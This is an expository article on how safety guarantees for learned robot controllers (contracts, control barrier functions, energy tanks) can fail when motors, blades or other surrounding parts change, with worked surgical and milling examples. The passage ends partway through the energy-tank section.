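# Safety guarantees for learned robot components when the rest of the machine changes

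## What a safety guarantee for a component says, and what it leaves to the rest of the system

A learned component is a part of a machine, usually a neural network, whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data instead of writing as rules. On robots and heavy vehicles, such components recognise objects, estimate positions and sometimes steer. For some of them, researchers can show a safety guarantee, which is a property that the component has whenever the guarantee's assumptions hold. A network might keep a blade out of a forbidden region as long as the motors respond within a stated time. The assumptions mostly concern the rest of the machine and its surroundings, such as the motors, brakes, tools, other software and worksite. If one of these changes, the guarantee can stop holding even though the component is the same.

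Suppose a cutting machine has a controller, the part that turns measurements into commands for motors, valves or brakes. The controller never lets the blade travel faster than 0.3 m/s, and the brake slows the blade at 5 m/s². A body that decelerates steadily at a from a speed v stops within v²/2a, which here is 0.09/10 = 0.009 m, or 9 mm. If the nearest thing the blade must not touch is 12 mm away, the machine is safe. Now a technician fits a heavier blade that doubles the moving mass. The brake exerts the same force as before, so the deceleration falls to 2.5 m/s² and the stopping distance grows to 18 mm, which is too far. The controller still does everything its makers showed it would do. Someone would have to lower the speed limit to about 0.21 m/s to bring the stopping distance back to 9 mm, and the controller cannot detect that this is necessary. A delay can also make the machine unsafe,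 even with the original blade. If new software makes the brake engage 20 milliseconds later, the blade travels another 6 mm before it begins to slow, which brings the total to 15 mm and exceeds the 12 mm available.

Both are downstream changes, meaning changes in whatever receives or acts on a component's output. In this kind of machine, their effects return to the component through a closed loop, in which commands move the blade, sensors measure where it went, and the measurement becomes the controller's next input. A heavier blade overshoots, the sensor reports the overshoot, and the controller must respond to a position that it would never have encountered with the lighter one.

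### Contracts

A contract, an idea from software engineering, pairs a component's assumptions with its guarantees. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to systems that evolve in time, such as vehicles under automatic control. In that paper, a contract consists of a set D of input signals that the component is assumed to receive and a set Ω of acceptable combinations of input and output. A component satisfies the contract if, for every input d in D and every output y that it can produce from d, the combination (d, y) lies in Ω. The contract places no requirement on the component's output for inputs outside D.

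In one example from Sharf and colleagues, the input is a constant between −1 and 1, and the contract requires the output to be within 2⁻ᵏ of it after k steps. A component that copies its input satisfies this. So does one that starts at zero and covers half of the remaining distance at every step, since its error is at most 1 at the start and halves each time. But the second component's guarantee depends on where it starts. If it starts at −1 and the input is 1, its first error is 2, and the contract allows only 1. Sharf and colleagues therefore include the permitted starting states in the description of the system. They point out that unless these are specified, it is meaningless to ask whether the output stays in a safe set (the states of the machine that count as safe).

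For the cutting machine, the assumption might read "the brake delivers at least 5 m/s²" and the guarantee "the blade stops within 9 mm of a stop command". With the heavier blade, the contract no longer applies, although nobody has broken it. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) likens contracts to component datasheets. The comparison fits because a datasheet also gives figures only for a stated range.

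However well a component is designed, its guarantee still depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, give the example of a logic circuit designed to receive a 0 or a 1 on each input line. If the voltage on one line is halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, the circuit may produce an output that is neither 0 nor 1.

### Two parts that rely on each other

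Contracts let engineers derive the safety of a whole system from what they have shown about its parts and their connections, an approach called compositional assurance. The central step is the assume-guarantee rule, which *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) states for two components. Engineers verify that component A delivers a property p if its surroundings deliver q, and that component B delivers q if its surroundings deliver p. When they connect A and B, each becomes the surroundings of the other, and under various technical conditions the pair delivers both p and q.

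*Modular Certification* uses Rushby's standard example, an aircraft in which the engine controller software and the thrust reverser software are each certified on assumptions about what the other does. The guarantees for the cutting machine's brake and controller could depend on each other in the same way. Suppose the brake delivers 5 m/s² only at speeds up to 0.3 m/s, because stopping from higher speeds overheats it, and the controller can hold the blade to 0.3 m/s only if the brake delivers 5 m/s² whenever the blade runs ahead.

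This reasoning looks circular, but it is sometimes valid. Abadi and Lamport show the difference with two small programs. One repeatedly copies the value of d into c, the other copies the value of c into d, and both values start at 0. For the property "always 0", the first program keeps c at 0 if d stays at 0, and the second keeps d at 0 if c stays at 0. Together they do keep both values at 0 forever. For the property "eventually 1", the first program will bring c to 1 if d eventually becomes 1, and the second will bring d to 1 if c eventually becomes 1. Both conditional claims are true, but when the programs run together, both values stay at 0.

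The difference lies in how the properties can fail. "Always 0" can fail only at a particular moment, which makes it what computer scientists call a safety property. If the pair broke it, one program would have to do so first, breaking its guarantee while its assumption still held, which its contract rules out. A program can fail to deliver "eventually 1" by delaying forever, so there is no moment at which one program fails first, and the argument does not apply. Abadi and Lamport accordingly read a contract strictly, so that the guarantee may become false only after the assumption has become false.

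Abadi and Plotkin write in *A Logical View of Composition* that the circular principle in its plain form is "not sound in general". They prove it sound for two safety properties that constrain separate processes. If both properties were the same statement M, each contract would read "M, provided that M", which any component satisfies and which proves nothing. Their proof goes step by step through a run of the system. Both properties hold at the start. At each later step one process acts, and because its assumption has held until then, its guarantee still holds after the step.

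Physical machines move continuously rather than in steps, and this reopens the problem. Consider two quantities x and y, both starting at 0, where x grows at the rate √y and y grows at the rate √x. Each stays at 0 as long as the other does, but the equations also allow both to grow together as t²/4. Both are then positive at every time after zero, so there is no first moment of failure, and neither quantity leaves 0 before the other. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) states that the joint conclusion does not follow directly for continuous systems, and refers to a counterexample with this kind of infinitely steep response. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) treats systems that mix smooth motion with sudden jumps, as any machine under computer control does. It proves that the ordinary reading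 of a contract suffices for components in a chain, where the first one's guaranteed output only has to fall within the second one's assumptions. The ordinary reading is generally insufficient for components in a feedback loop, so the paper introduces a stronger one.

A stronger reading can require each guarantee to keep holding for a short time after its assumption fails. The pair with the square roots fails that test because each quantity reacts to the other without lag. A digital controller that reads its sensors once per cycle and acts in the next cycle has the lag built in. A robot's controller always works in a closed loop, so anyone who applies the rule to a robot has to check the extra conditions.

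### Replacing a part

Sharf and colleagues note that, without contracts, even a minuscule change in one component forces engineers to restart the verification of the whole system. With contracts, they can replace a part if the new one assumes no more than the old one and guarantees no less. In the notation above, a new contract (D₁, Ω₁) can stand in for (D₂, Ω₂) if D₁ contains all of D₂ and if, for inputs in D₂, Ω₂ accepts every combination that Ω₁ accepts. The rule holds because the new contract allows every input that the old one allowed, so the new part must meet its own guarantee on those inputs, and that guarantee is at least as strict as the old one.

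Suppose the cutting machine's brake were rated to decelerate moving masses of up to 2 kg at 5 m/s² or more, at temperatures up to 60 °C. A brake rated at 6 m/s² for masses up to 3 kg over the same temperatures could replace it without anyone reopening the argument about the controller. A brake rated at 8 m/s² but only up to 40 °C could not, because its rating, though higher, depends on a stricter temperature limit.

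The rule applies both when a learned component changes and when its surroundings do. According to Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, engineers who update the network need not verify the complete system again if they can show that the new version satisfies the same externally visible contracts. If the network stays the same and its surroundings change, engineers need to check that the new surroundings still meet the assumptions behind the network's guarantee. Zheng and colleagues propose that the contract cover the meaning of the data as well as its format, including units, coordinate systems, how long a value is valid and how unknown objects are handled. For example, a new camera driver could pass every format check while reporting centimetres in a field where the old one reported millimetres.

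The replacement rule protects only the properties that the contract mentions. A brake that stops the blade at 12 m/s² satisfies a contract that requires at least 5 m/s². It may also jolt the frame hard enough to blur the picture from a camera bolted to it, but if no contract mentions vibration, the rule still permits the replacement.

### Interactions that nobody planned

Rushby's paper is about failures of this sort. He writes that when a safety-critical system fails, the investigation generally finds an unexpected interaction among components. He distinguishes interactions along a pathway that nobody had foreseen from those in which something unforeseen travels along a known pathway.

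Partitioning guards against unforeseen pathways by restricting the routes through which components can influence each other. Older aircraft were partitioned as a by-product of their construction, because the autopilot and the flight management system ran on separate computers. A faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not stop it from computing. Modern aircraft run many functions on shared processors and networks, so engineers have to rebuild the barriers deliberately. On a processor, a minimal operating layer called a separation kernel stops one program from writing into another's memory or monopolising computing time. On a network, additional devices limit how often or when each component may transmit, because a faulty one might otherwise transmit constantly and block the others. The configuration that specifies all the permitted routes can take up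 many megabytes. Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection* defines the goal as ensuring that no behaviour of component Y has any effect on the safety properties of component X.

Software that has been formally proved correct still needs the protection of partitioning. Rushby explains in the slides of his 2011 talk that neighbouring software may contain errors and that random hardware faults can affect even a correct program. Partitioning preserves prior properties, so results that held before a new component was added still hold afterwards.

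That is close to what someone modifying a robot would want, but partitioning provides it only for influence that passes through computers and networks. A heavier blade affects the controller mechanically, which a separation kernel can't prevent. Partitioning alone is enough for properties that amount to an absence of information flow, such as nothing passing from a secret file to a public one. Rushby says that most notions of safety are different because they emerge from the interactions of many components, and goes further in *Composition of Critical Properties*, remarking that in most systems almost every component can indirectly affect every other one.

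Unforeseen behaviour along a known pathway is harder to deal with, as Rushby's worked example shows. A self-checking pair consists of two identical processors that receive the same input, perform the same calculation and send their results to a checker. If the results differ, the pair shuts down. An obvious weakness is that both processors might fail and produce the same wrong answer. Rushby used an automatic search for counterexamples and found four assumptions in total, several of which concern the part that distributes the input. Suppose this part delivers two different wrong values to two healthy processors, and the calculation happens to give the same result for both. The results match, so the checker lets a wrong answer through. The distributor can be as simple as a solder joint between two wires. A bad joint adds resistance and lowers the voltage, so one processor reads the weak signal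 as 1 and the other reads it as 0. The designer can guard against this by sending the inputs to the checker along with the results, but that doesn't catch the case in which both processors receive the same wrong value.

Rushby recommends wrappers and runtime monitors to guard against surprises of this kind. They check during operation whether a condition still holds, and in some designs they hand over to a simpler, better understood fallback controller. These make failures rarer or milder, but to rule failures out, engineers have to verify the interactions themselves. Rushby sees a practical obstacle to using the assume-guarantee rule for this, because teams that develop two components without knowing about each other would need luck or foresight to make assumptions and guarantees that fit. One way around this is to calculate the weakest assumptions under which a component still works, then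 check each candidate environment against them.

Rushby argues that regulators examine whole systems because safety has to hold all the time. Engineers can usually predict a system's behaviour from its parts, which is good enough for a music player, but a safety regulator must look at the components together in one specific machine. His example is the US Federal Aviation Administration, which he says certifies only airplanes and engines. That is slightly too strong, since the federal rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017) also provide for approvals of propellers and individual "articles". His reasoning still holds, because approving a part on its own cannot cover interactions that arise only when someone installs it. In 2011, Rushby called it generally infeasible to guarantee critical properties by composition alone, and he offered his methods as a research agenda.

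### What learning adds

Everything so far applies to a hand-written controller as much as to a neural network. Learning makes three things worse.

Nobody has written down what the learned component should do. Engineers can't specify a pedestrian detector as they would a brake, because they can't write a rule for which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, so they train a network instead. Zheng and colleagues describe learning-enabled systems as ones whose behaviour cannot be completely specified or analysed at the level of the model. They propose stating requirements in terms of objects, distances and times, where people can state them, and writing contracts for the points at which the network passes its results to other software. Such a document records the conditions under which the network should work and the properties its outputs should have. They note that it is not yet a guarantee,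 because someone still has to supply evidence that the network meets it.

That evidence is often statistical, which makes it hard to use in the assume-guarantee rule. Suppose tests show that a vision network keeps its position error within the agreed bound in 99% of images. At 30 images a second, that leaves about 18 violations a minute. The rule for closed loops requires that no component ever be the first to break its guarantee, so a single bad image is enough to invalidate the argument. A system designer can still use the figure, for example by requiring that the machine tolerate brief errors, but then has to prove a weaker statement about the whole system. Zheng and colleagues also insist that engineers keep a probabilistic guarantee's assumptions about the distribution of inputs when they combine it with other guarantees.

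Those assumptions are the second difficulty. Somebody chose the valid range of a hand-written controller and can look it up, but a network's range depends on its training data, and often nobody has recorded where it ends. If all the training runs used blades between 1 and 2 kg, that range is in effect an assumption of the component, even if it appears in no document. Formal methods can partly help. Existing tools calculate which outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs, and Zheng and colleagues report that these tools can handle networks of the size common in control and perception. Researchers have also verified networks together with the machine around them, including a learned controller for emergency braking. Such proofs cover the closed loop, as they should, but they rely on a mathematical model of the machine. In the braking example, the proof uses specific values for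 the vehicle's mass and brake strength, so changing either requires a new proof.

The third difficulty is that a learned controller's commands affect its later inputs, so a downstream change can carry it outside the range of its training data even when the worksite, lighting and material stay the same. In the cutting machine with the original blade, every training run ended within 9 mm of the stop command. With the heavier blade, the second half of each stop, from 9 mm to 18 mm, consists of positions that no training run contained. Anyone can read a written rule such as "apply full braking until the speed is zero" and confirm that it gives the same command at 15 mm as at 5 mm, but the network's command at 15 mm is an extrapolation. If that command is poor, the blade moves still further from the data, and the next command is even less trustworthy. An engineer who retests the unchanged network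 on its old recordings after the blade change will find nothing wrong, because the recordings all come from the lighter blade.

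## A surgical cutting robot whose verified speed limit depends on its motors

Surgeons can treat early cancers of the digestive tract by endoscopic submucosal dissection, in which they cut around a tumour through an endoscope and remove it in one piece for a pathologist to examine. Cutting into the tumour can spoil that examination, and cutting too far outside it damages healthy tissue. *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation* (Kim, Iturrate and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller that automates the marking and cutting steps. The controller limits how fast the blade may approach a tumour, and the mathematical argument for that limit depends on how quickly the motors respond to commands.

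The design takes the centre and size of each tumour as given. Software places marking points around the tumour and joins them with straight lines to form the cutting path. Nothing in this path comes from training data, so the robot has no learned component. But the safety part of the controller accepts a desired velocity from any source, so a neural network could supply it instead of the marking points without changing the safety argument.

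Kim and colleagues define a safe set for each tumour, made up of all positions of the tool's tip at least a distance r from the tumour's centre. They choose r to suit the tumour's size. If there are several tumours, the tip must stay in all the safe sets at once.

They tested the design only in simulation, on a model of an arm 3.7 mm across with one sliding joint and two rotating ones. In each of three scenarios, they put some marking points inside a forbidden circle so that the path itself was unsafe. One scenario had a single tumour. The other two each had two tumours close together, one to remove and one to leave alone. The tip did not cross a boundary in any scenario.

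### Control barrier functions

The part that corrects the path relies on a control barrier function. This is a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and for which some available command always satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Here α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. For the endoscopic robot, h is the gap between the tip and the boundary, which equals the tip's distance from the tumour's centre minus r. The condition allows the gap to close at a speed of at most αh. With α = 2 per second, the tip may approach at up to 100 mm/s when the gap is 50 mm, at up to 20 mm/s when it is 10 mm, and not at all at the boundary. If the gap starts at h₀ and the condition always holds, the gap after time t is at least h₀e^(−αt), so it never reaches zero.

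In every control cycle, a filter finds the velocity that satisfies the condition for all tumours and is closest to the desired one. If the desired velocity is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, with a single tumour, the filter reduces only the component towards the tumour. If the desired velocity is 30 mm/s towards the tumour and 15 mm/s sideways when the gap is 10 mm, the filter reduces the speed towards the tumour to 20 mm/s and keeps the sideways speed at 15 mm/s.

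A small α makes the robot conservative, meaning that it slows down far from the boundary. Kim and colleagues repeated their simulations with several values and found that the robot became less conservative as α grew. They also warn that an excessively large α might violate the guarantee. This limit comes from the motors rather than from the condition above, where h₀e^(−αt) is positive for any α.

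### What the theorem requires of the motors

The filter calculates a velocity, but motors produce forces, and the arm takes time to reach that velocity. Engineers could write the barrier condition in terms of forces instead, but they would then need an accurate model of the arm's masses and friction, which is hard to obtain for a tendon-driven endoscopic robot. Many robots also rule out this approach because their force control runs in inaccessible internal loops and they accept only velocity commands, as *Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out.

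Kim and colleagues rely on a theorem from *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) that does not require the model. The theorem applies when a robot's motor controller tracks the safe velocity and the tracking error, the difference between the actual and commanded velocity, shrinks exponentially at a rate λ. If λ is greater than α and the starting error is small enough, the robot never leaves the safe set.

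A short calculation shows why, and also what "small enough" means. Let E be the size of the starting error, and suppose the error at time t is at most Ee^(−λt). In the worst case all of it points towards the boundary, so dh/dt ≥ −αh − Ee^(−λt). Solving this gives

h(t) ≥ (h₀ − E/(λ−α)) e^(−αt) + (E/(λ−α)) e^(−λt).

If λ exceeds α, the second term is positive. The first term is at least zero if h₀ ≥ E/(λ−α), so a robot that starts close to the boundary must start with a small error. For a closely related result, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) gives the intuition that the simplified motion must not approach the boundary faster than the real machine can track it.

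Molnar and colleagues tried the method on a simulated Segway, a racing drone and a four-legged robot. The drone and the four-legged robot both avoided obstacles with α = 0.2 per second, although they move in entirely different ways. The method is "model-free" in that the filter contains no masses or motor constants, but these still matter because they determine λ. For a simple motor controller, which pushes back in proportion to the velocity error, Molnar and colleagues calculate λ as the smallest gain divided by the largest inertia. A heavier tool or a motor that can only run at a lower gain therefore lowers λ. In contract terms, λ is one of the filter's assumptions. Kim and colleagues chose its value heuristically and suggest estimating it from data in future.

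### Replacing the motors

Suppose that the blade starts at rest, 50 mm from the boundary, and that the path leads straight at the tumour. The filter uses α = 2 per second and commands the fastest approach it allows, which is αh. The motors follow with a simple lag, so the blade's acceleration is λ times the difference between the commanded and the actual velocity. Together these give

h″ + λh′ + λαh = 0,

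where h′ and h″ are the first and second derivatives of the gap. This is also the equation of a damped spring. A damped spring released from rest returns without overshooting if the damping is strong enough, which here means λ² ≥ 4λα, or λ ≥ 4α. In the robot, an overshoot would carry the blade across the boundary.

The original motors have λ = 10 per second, above the required 8. The gap closes to 1 mm after about 1.6 seconds and never reaches zero. Then a technician installs replacement motors with λ = 4, and the gap becomes 50e^(−2t)(cos 2t + sin 2t) millimetres. It reaches zero after 1.18 seconds, with the blade still moving at 13 mm/s, and the blade travels about 2.2 mm past the boundary before it turns back. The filter is unchanged and its commands are correct throughout. It commands zero speed at the boundary and a retreat beyond it.

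The replacement motors nevertheless satisfy both of the theorem's inequalities. Their λ of 4 exceeds the α of 2. The starting error is 100 mm/s, because the filter commands 100 mm/s while the blade is at rest, so E/(λ−α) is 50 mm, exactly the starting gap. But the assumption about tracking fails. Motors with a simple lag remove the error at rate λ if the command is constant, but here the command keeps falling as the gap closes, which keeps creating new error. For the first 0.39 seconds the lag is harmless, since the blade is slower than the command. After that the blade is faster than the command, and it is still too fast when it reaches the boundary.

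The table shows the result for other motors, with the same filter and starting position.

| λ of the motors (per second) | Is λ greater than α? | Is the starting error small enough? | Distance past the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | yes | none |
| 8 | yes | yes | none |
| 5 | yes | yes | 0.9 mm |
| 4 | yes | just | 2.2 mm |
| 3 | yes | no | 4.4 mm |

If a heavier tool doubled the inertia of an arm with λ = 10, λ would fall to 5 and the blade would cross the boundary, even with the same motors.

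One simulation by Molnar and colleagues shows the same pattern. A robot with λ = 1 avoided two obstacles when α was 0.1 or 0.2 but violated the safety condition when α was 0.5 or 1, even though 0.5 is well below λ. The rule λ ≥ 4α puts the limit on α at 0.25, between the values that worked and those that did not. However, the rule was derived for motion along a line, and their robot moved in two dimensions.

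The theorem still holds. Molnar and colleagues prove which motor controllers satisfy its assumption that tracking error shrinks exponentially. A simple proportional controller does not satisfy it when the command changes. The controller that satisfies it even then calculates the necessary forces from a complete model of the arm, so the full guarantee requires the model that the method was meant to avoid. *Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions* (2025) calls exponentially shrinking error "ideal tracking".

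For less ideal tracking, Molnar and colleagues prove only that the robot stays in an enlarged safe set. How far this set extends beyond the original boundary depends on the disturbance, and a changing command counts as a disturbance. Kim and colleagues use the simple controller. The result they cite covers only the enlarged set, although they write that the original set is protected.

With the replacement motors, the filter's command changes by at most 129 mm/s every second, so the blade can exceed the commanded speed by at most 129/4, or about 32 mm/s. A bound based only on this figure allows the blade to go 32/2 = 16 mm past the boundary. The blade actually goes 2.2 mm past it, so the bound is correct but too loose to be of much use to a surgeon.

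An acceptance test could miss this problem. A technician could command a constant speed and time the response. With a simple lag, the error falls to 37% of its starting value in 1/λ seconds, which is 0.25 seconds for the replacement motors. The technician would correctly conclude that λ is 4, and the motors would pass if the test sheet required only that λ exceed α. To catch the problem, the sheet would have to require that λ exceed 4α, or specify a test in which the command changes as it does during cutting.

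Even λ is hard to measure on an endoscopic robot. Kim and colleagues explain that engineers cannot attach position sensors to the joints of such tendon-driven arms. The tendons also show hysteresis, meaning that their effect depends on their earlier movements, so a joint may not move exactly as its motor does. The software then has a poor estimate of the tip's velocity, which is one of the two numbers that the motor controller compares. Tendon wear might make this estimate worse even if no one has replaced a part.

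### A learned cutting skill with a limited tilt

In *Safe Execution of Learned Orientation Skills with Conic Control Barrier Functions*, Shen, Saveriano and colleagues (2024) taught a seven-jointed arm a cutting motion by guiding it through the motion by hand five times. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the recordings. Given the blade's current orientation, the model returns the angular velocity with which the blade should turn. During cutting, an operator can use a hand-held device to adjust the blade's tilt, which determines the shape of the incision.

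The safe set is a cone around the orientation that the learned motion prescribes at each moment, and the blade's axis may lie anywhere inside it. Shen and colleagues derive the cone's width from the demonstrations, so it is wider where the five recordings differed more. The barrier function is the cosine of the blade's angle from the cone's axis minus the cosine of the largest permitted angle, so it is zero when the blade is at the limit. A filter adds the operator's input to the learned motion and changes the sum as little as possible to keep the blade inside the cone.

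Six people each tried the system twice, and some of their inputs would have tilted the blade past the limit. Shen and colleagues recorded no violations with the filter on, but without it the tilt exceeded the limit by about 2.2 times the permitted angle on average.

The proof behind the filter assumes that the orientation changes exactly as commanded, so it contains nothing like λ. On the real robot, the filter's output sets a target orientation, and a separate controller pulls the blade towards the target like a spring with a stiffness of 75 newton-metres per radian. The guarantee therefore covers the target, and the blade can deviate from it. If tissue pushes sideways with 10 newtons on a blade 15 cm from the point about which the arm turns it, the resulting torque of 1.5 newton-metres deflects the blade by 0.02 radians, or about 1.1 degrees. Shen and colleagues set the narrowest permitted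 cone to exactly 0.02 radians, so this deflection could use up the whole allowance. Halving the stiffness to make the arm gentler, or fitting a blade twice as long, would double the deflection without changing the learned skill or the filter.

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, put a filter of this kind around neural networks that perform surgical tasks. Another network models the robot by predicting how the tool's position and orientation will change in response to a velocity command. They report a near-zero rate of violations in simulation and on a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a common surgical robot.

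A learned model of this kind includes the behaviour of the motors the robot had when the researchers recorded the training data. Hu and colleagues add two protections against errors in the model. The first keeps the tool close to states from the demonstrations, because the model is unreliable elsewhere. This would not reveal a change of motors, since slower motors can take the tool through the same positions. The second enlarges the safety margin according to the difference between predicted and actual motion. They measure this difference while the robot is running, so an engineer who repeated the measurement after replacing the motors should find a larger difference.

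### A tumour in the wrong place

Kim and colleagues assume that the position and size of every tumour are known in advance. In an operation, software would have to estimate them from the endoscope's camera, and the researchers suggest using neural networks for this. A learned component would then define the safe set instead of defining the path.

The filter keeps the blade at least a distance r from the estimated centre of the tumour. Suppose the tumour has a radius of 8 mm and r is 10 mm, which leaves a margin of 2 mm. If the estimated centre is 3 mm off, the blade can come within 7 mm of the true centre and cut 1 mm into the tumour. The theorem still holds for the circle around the estimated centre, so the calculated h stays at or above zero and a runtime monitor that checks h would report nothing. Faster motors would not prevent the cut.

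*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) studies this kind of mismatch in a safety filter for a remotely operated robot that works electrical switches. The researchers moved the switch panel and gave the filter either the old map or the updated geometry. In 12 attempts on real hardware, an operator worked the correct switch and then deliberately steered towards a neighbouring one. The robot never operated the wrong switch, and the filter triggered an automatic return in 11 of the 12 attempts.

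Tissue also moves during surgery. If a tumour drifts towards the blade at 5 mm/s and the filter treats it as stationary, the filter commands a retreat only after the blade has crossed the boundary, at a speed of α times the depth. Even with perfect motors and an up-to-date position, the blade settles where its retreat speed equals the tumour's speed, which is 5/2 = 2.5 mm inside the boundary for α = 2 and 5 mm inside for α = 1. A smaller α protects against slow motors but makes a moving tumour more dangerous, so an engineer who lowers α after a motor replacement has to recheck the assumption that the tissue is stationary.

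### Safety margins and their cost

Engineers can reasonably reply that no real motor tracks perfectly, so a competent design includes a margin for imperfect tracking, and that margin will also absorb moderate changes. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tested this on a heavy truck with no trailer, using a hand-written controller that involved no learning. The truck had to keep a safe distance behind a vehicle that braked hard, and h was the actual distance minus the distance needed at the current speeds.

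The filter kept the truck safe in simulation but failed consistently on the road. The truck's real acceleration lagged behind the command, and the two differed by up to about 4 m/s². Alan and colleagues then added a margin designed for differences of up to 4.5 m/s², which makes the truck brake earlier and harder. With one of their settings, the truck stayed safe in the tests, and h never fell below 0.35 m.

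The margin made the truck follow further back than intended. At 16 m/s, the intended distance behind the other vehicle was 25 m, and this setting added 4.7 m. A weaker setting added only 2.2 m, but h fell to −1.27 m. The most cautious one added 25 m, doubling the distance. An earlier simulation study, *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), observes that a truck with a large margin stays far back even at constant speed, which would probably lead other vehicles to cut in.

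The formal guarantee is also weaker than the test results suggest. For the setting with the 4.7 m loss, it guarantees only that h stays above −4.38 m. The truck did better, but that is an experimental finding about this truck. The guarantee also depends on the 4.5 m/s² figure, which Alan and colleagues obtained from measurements of their own truck. In the simplest version of their method, the guarantee allows an excursion beyond the boundary that grows with the square of the difference, so a new braking system with twice the difference would quadruple the allowed excursion.

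Margins make a guarantee more durable. An assumption that the motors' tracking error stays below a given value covers many motors, and a technician can check it after a repair. But the value has to be correct for the new part, and surgery leaves little room for a large margin. To make the replacement motors safe from a starting gap of 50 mm, the engineer could move the boundary outwards by about 2.1 mm. From 100 mm, the blade would arrive faster and the margin would have to be 4.1 mm. If two tumours have centres 24 mm apart and an r of 10 mm each, the corridor between their boundaries is 4 mm wide. A margin of 2.1 mm on each side closes it, so the robot can no longer cut between them.

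Slowing the blade protects tissue but takes more time. If the engineer lowers α from 2 to 1, the replacement motors satisfy λ ≥ 4α, but the blade needs 2.9 seconds instead of 1.6 to come within 1 mm of the boundary. An absolute speed limit also helps. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes a robot that removes part of a kidney with its tool limited to 2 mm/s during cutting. This gives a human supervisor about three seconds to react across a 6 mm margin, and the supervisor must also approve every cutting plan before the arm moves. With the same limit on the endoscopic robot and α back at 2, the filter would first slow the blade at a gap of 1 mm, and the replacement motors would carry it only about 0.07 mm past the boundary, but the 50 mm approach would take about 25 seconds.

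## A learned milling robot under an energy limit that survives retraining

Electric-car batteries come in many designs, and recyclers who take them apart often have no drawings and do not know what material they are cutting. In *Learning robotic milling strategies based on passive variable operational space interaction control*, Hathaway, Rastegarpanah and Stolkin (2023) train a robot for this work. A neural network adjusts the cut while the saw runs, and the controller keeps a running account of energy, which it uses to restrict what the network's commands can do. The proof behind this restriction does not depend on the network, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof. But the proof covers only some of the network's commands and relies on an assumption about everything beyond the robot's wrist, including the saw.

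### The robot and its results

The robot is a KUKA arm with a motorised circular saw at its wrist. An engineer supplies a path along the workpiece's surface, and the controller pulls the saw like a spring towards a set-point that moves along this path. The network is a policy, a rule for choosing actions from current measurements. It receives the saw's position error and velocity, and the force on the saw, and sets the spring's stiffness in three directions, the feed rate (how fast the set-point advances) and the depth of cut.

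Hathaway and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score rose with the volume of material removed and fell with time, force and deviation from the path. All training took place in simulation, where the force on each tooth of the saw is

b(Kₑ + K_c h).

Here b is the length of the cutting edge, h is the thickness of the chip, and Kₑ and K_c are constants that describe the material. The simulator sampled new constants and a new surface for each attempt, and the policy never received the constants as input.

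To check this force model, the researchers cut polyurethane foam, cardboard, corrugated plastic and mica with the real arm. The model's average forces differed from the measured ones by about 0.4 to 0.7 N. The researchers had fitted the model's constants to these same measurements, so the test shows that the model can reproduce such forces but not whether it can predict them. In this study, the learned policy did not cut any of the four materials.

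Its results come from 20 simulated trials. The baseline was an offline optimiser that knew the material and shape in advance and tried 115 simulated cuts. The policy took 24% longer on average, which is the basis for the claim that cutting times were within 25% of the optimum. Its force penalty was less than a third of the optimiser's. But the policy cut so shallowly that it removed only about 8% as much material per pass, so removing the same volume would take about 16 times as long. When the researchers added a fixed extra depth to the policy's choice, the average force penalty rose more than fivefold.

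### Why passive systems stay passive when connected

A system is passive if its stored energy never rises by more than the energy that it receives from outside. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022) give the definition in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*. If V is the stored energy, u the input and y the output, then for every input and every time t

V(t) − V(0) ≤ ∫ y·u dt,

with the integral running from 0 to t. For a machine, u can be a force and y a velocity, so their product is power. A weight on a spring is passive. A motor with its own power supply is not, because the supply adds energy that does not appear on the right-hand side.

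Roboticists want passivity because a passive robot stays stable in contact with any passive object, however hard or heavy. Califano and colleagues also cite a proof that, for any robot that is not passive, there is a passive object that makes the contact unstable.

Now connect two passive systems, A and B. Let p be the power that flows from B to A through the connection, and let p_A and p_B be the power that each receives from elsewhere. Passivity gives

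dV_A/dt ≤ p + p_A and dV_B/dt ≤ −p + p_B.

The same p appears in both lines with opposite signs, because at a mechanical contact the two surfaces move together and the forces on them are equal and opposite. Adding the lines removes p:

d(V_A + V_B)/dt ≤ p_A + p_B.

The combined system is therefore passive, and its stored energy is the sum of the two systems' stored energies. The circularity that complicates contracts does not arise, because each system satisfies its own inequality whatever the other does.

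The argument requires that the connection creates no energy, and software can violate this. Suppose a controller imitates a spring of stiffness k but applies the force late by a time T. For slow movements, the delayed force is roughly the correct spring force plus kT times the velocity. The extra force pushes the arm in the direction it is already moving. With k = 2,000 N/m and a delay of 2 milliseconds, a damping of 4 N·s/m cancels this extra force. If a software update lengthens the delay to 20 milliseconds, the arm needs a damping of 40 N·s/m.

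### The energy tank

A spring of fixed stiffness is passive, but it stops being passive if a policy can change its stiffness. If the saw is 20 mm from its set-point and the stiffness is 500 N/m, the spring stores 0.1 J. If the policy raises the stiffness to 2,000 N/m at that moment, the motors supply another 0.3 J and the spring stores 0.4 J. If a policy stiffened the spring whenever the saw was far from the set-point and softened it whenever the saw passed through the set-point, it would add energy on every swing.

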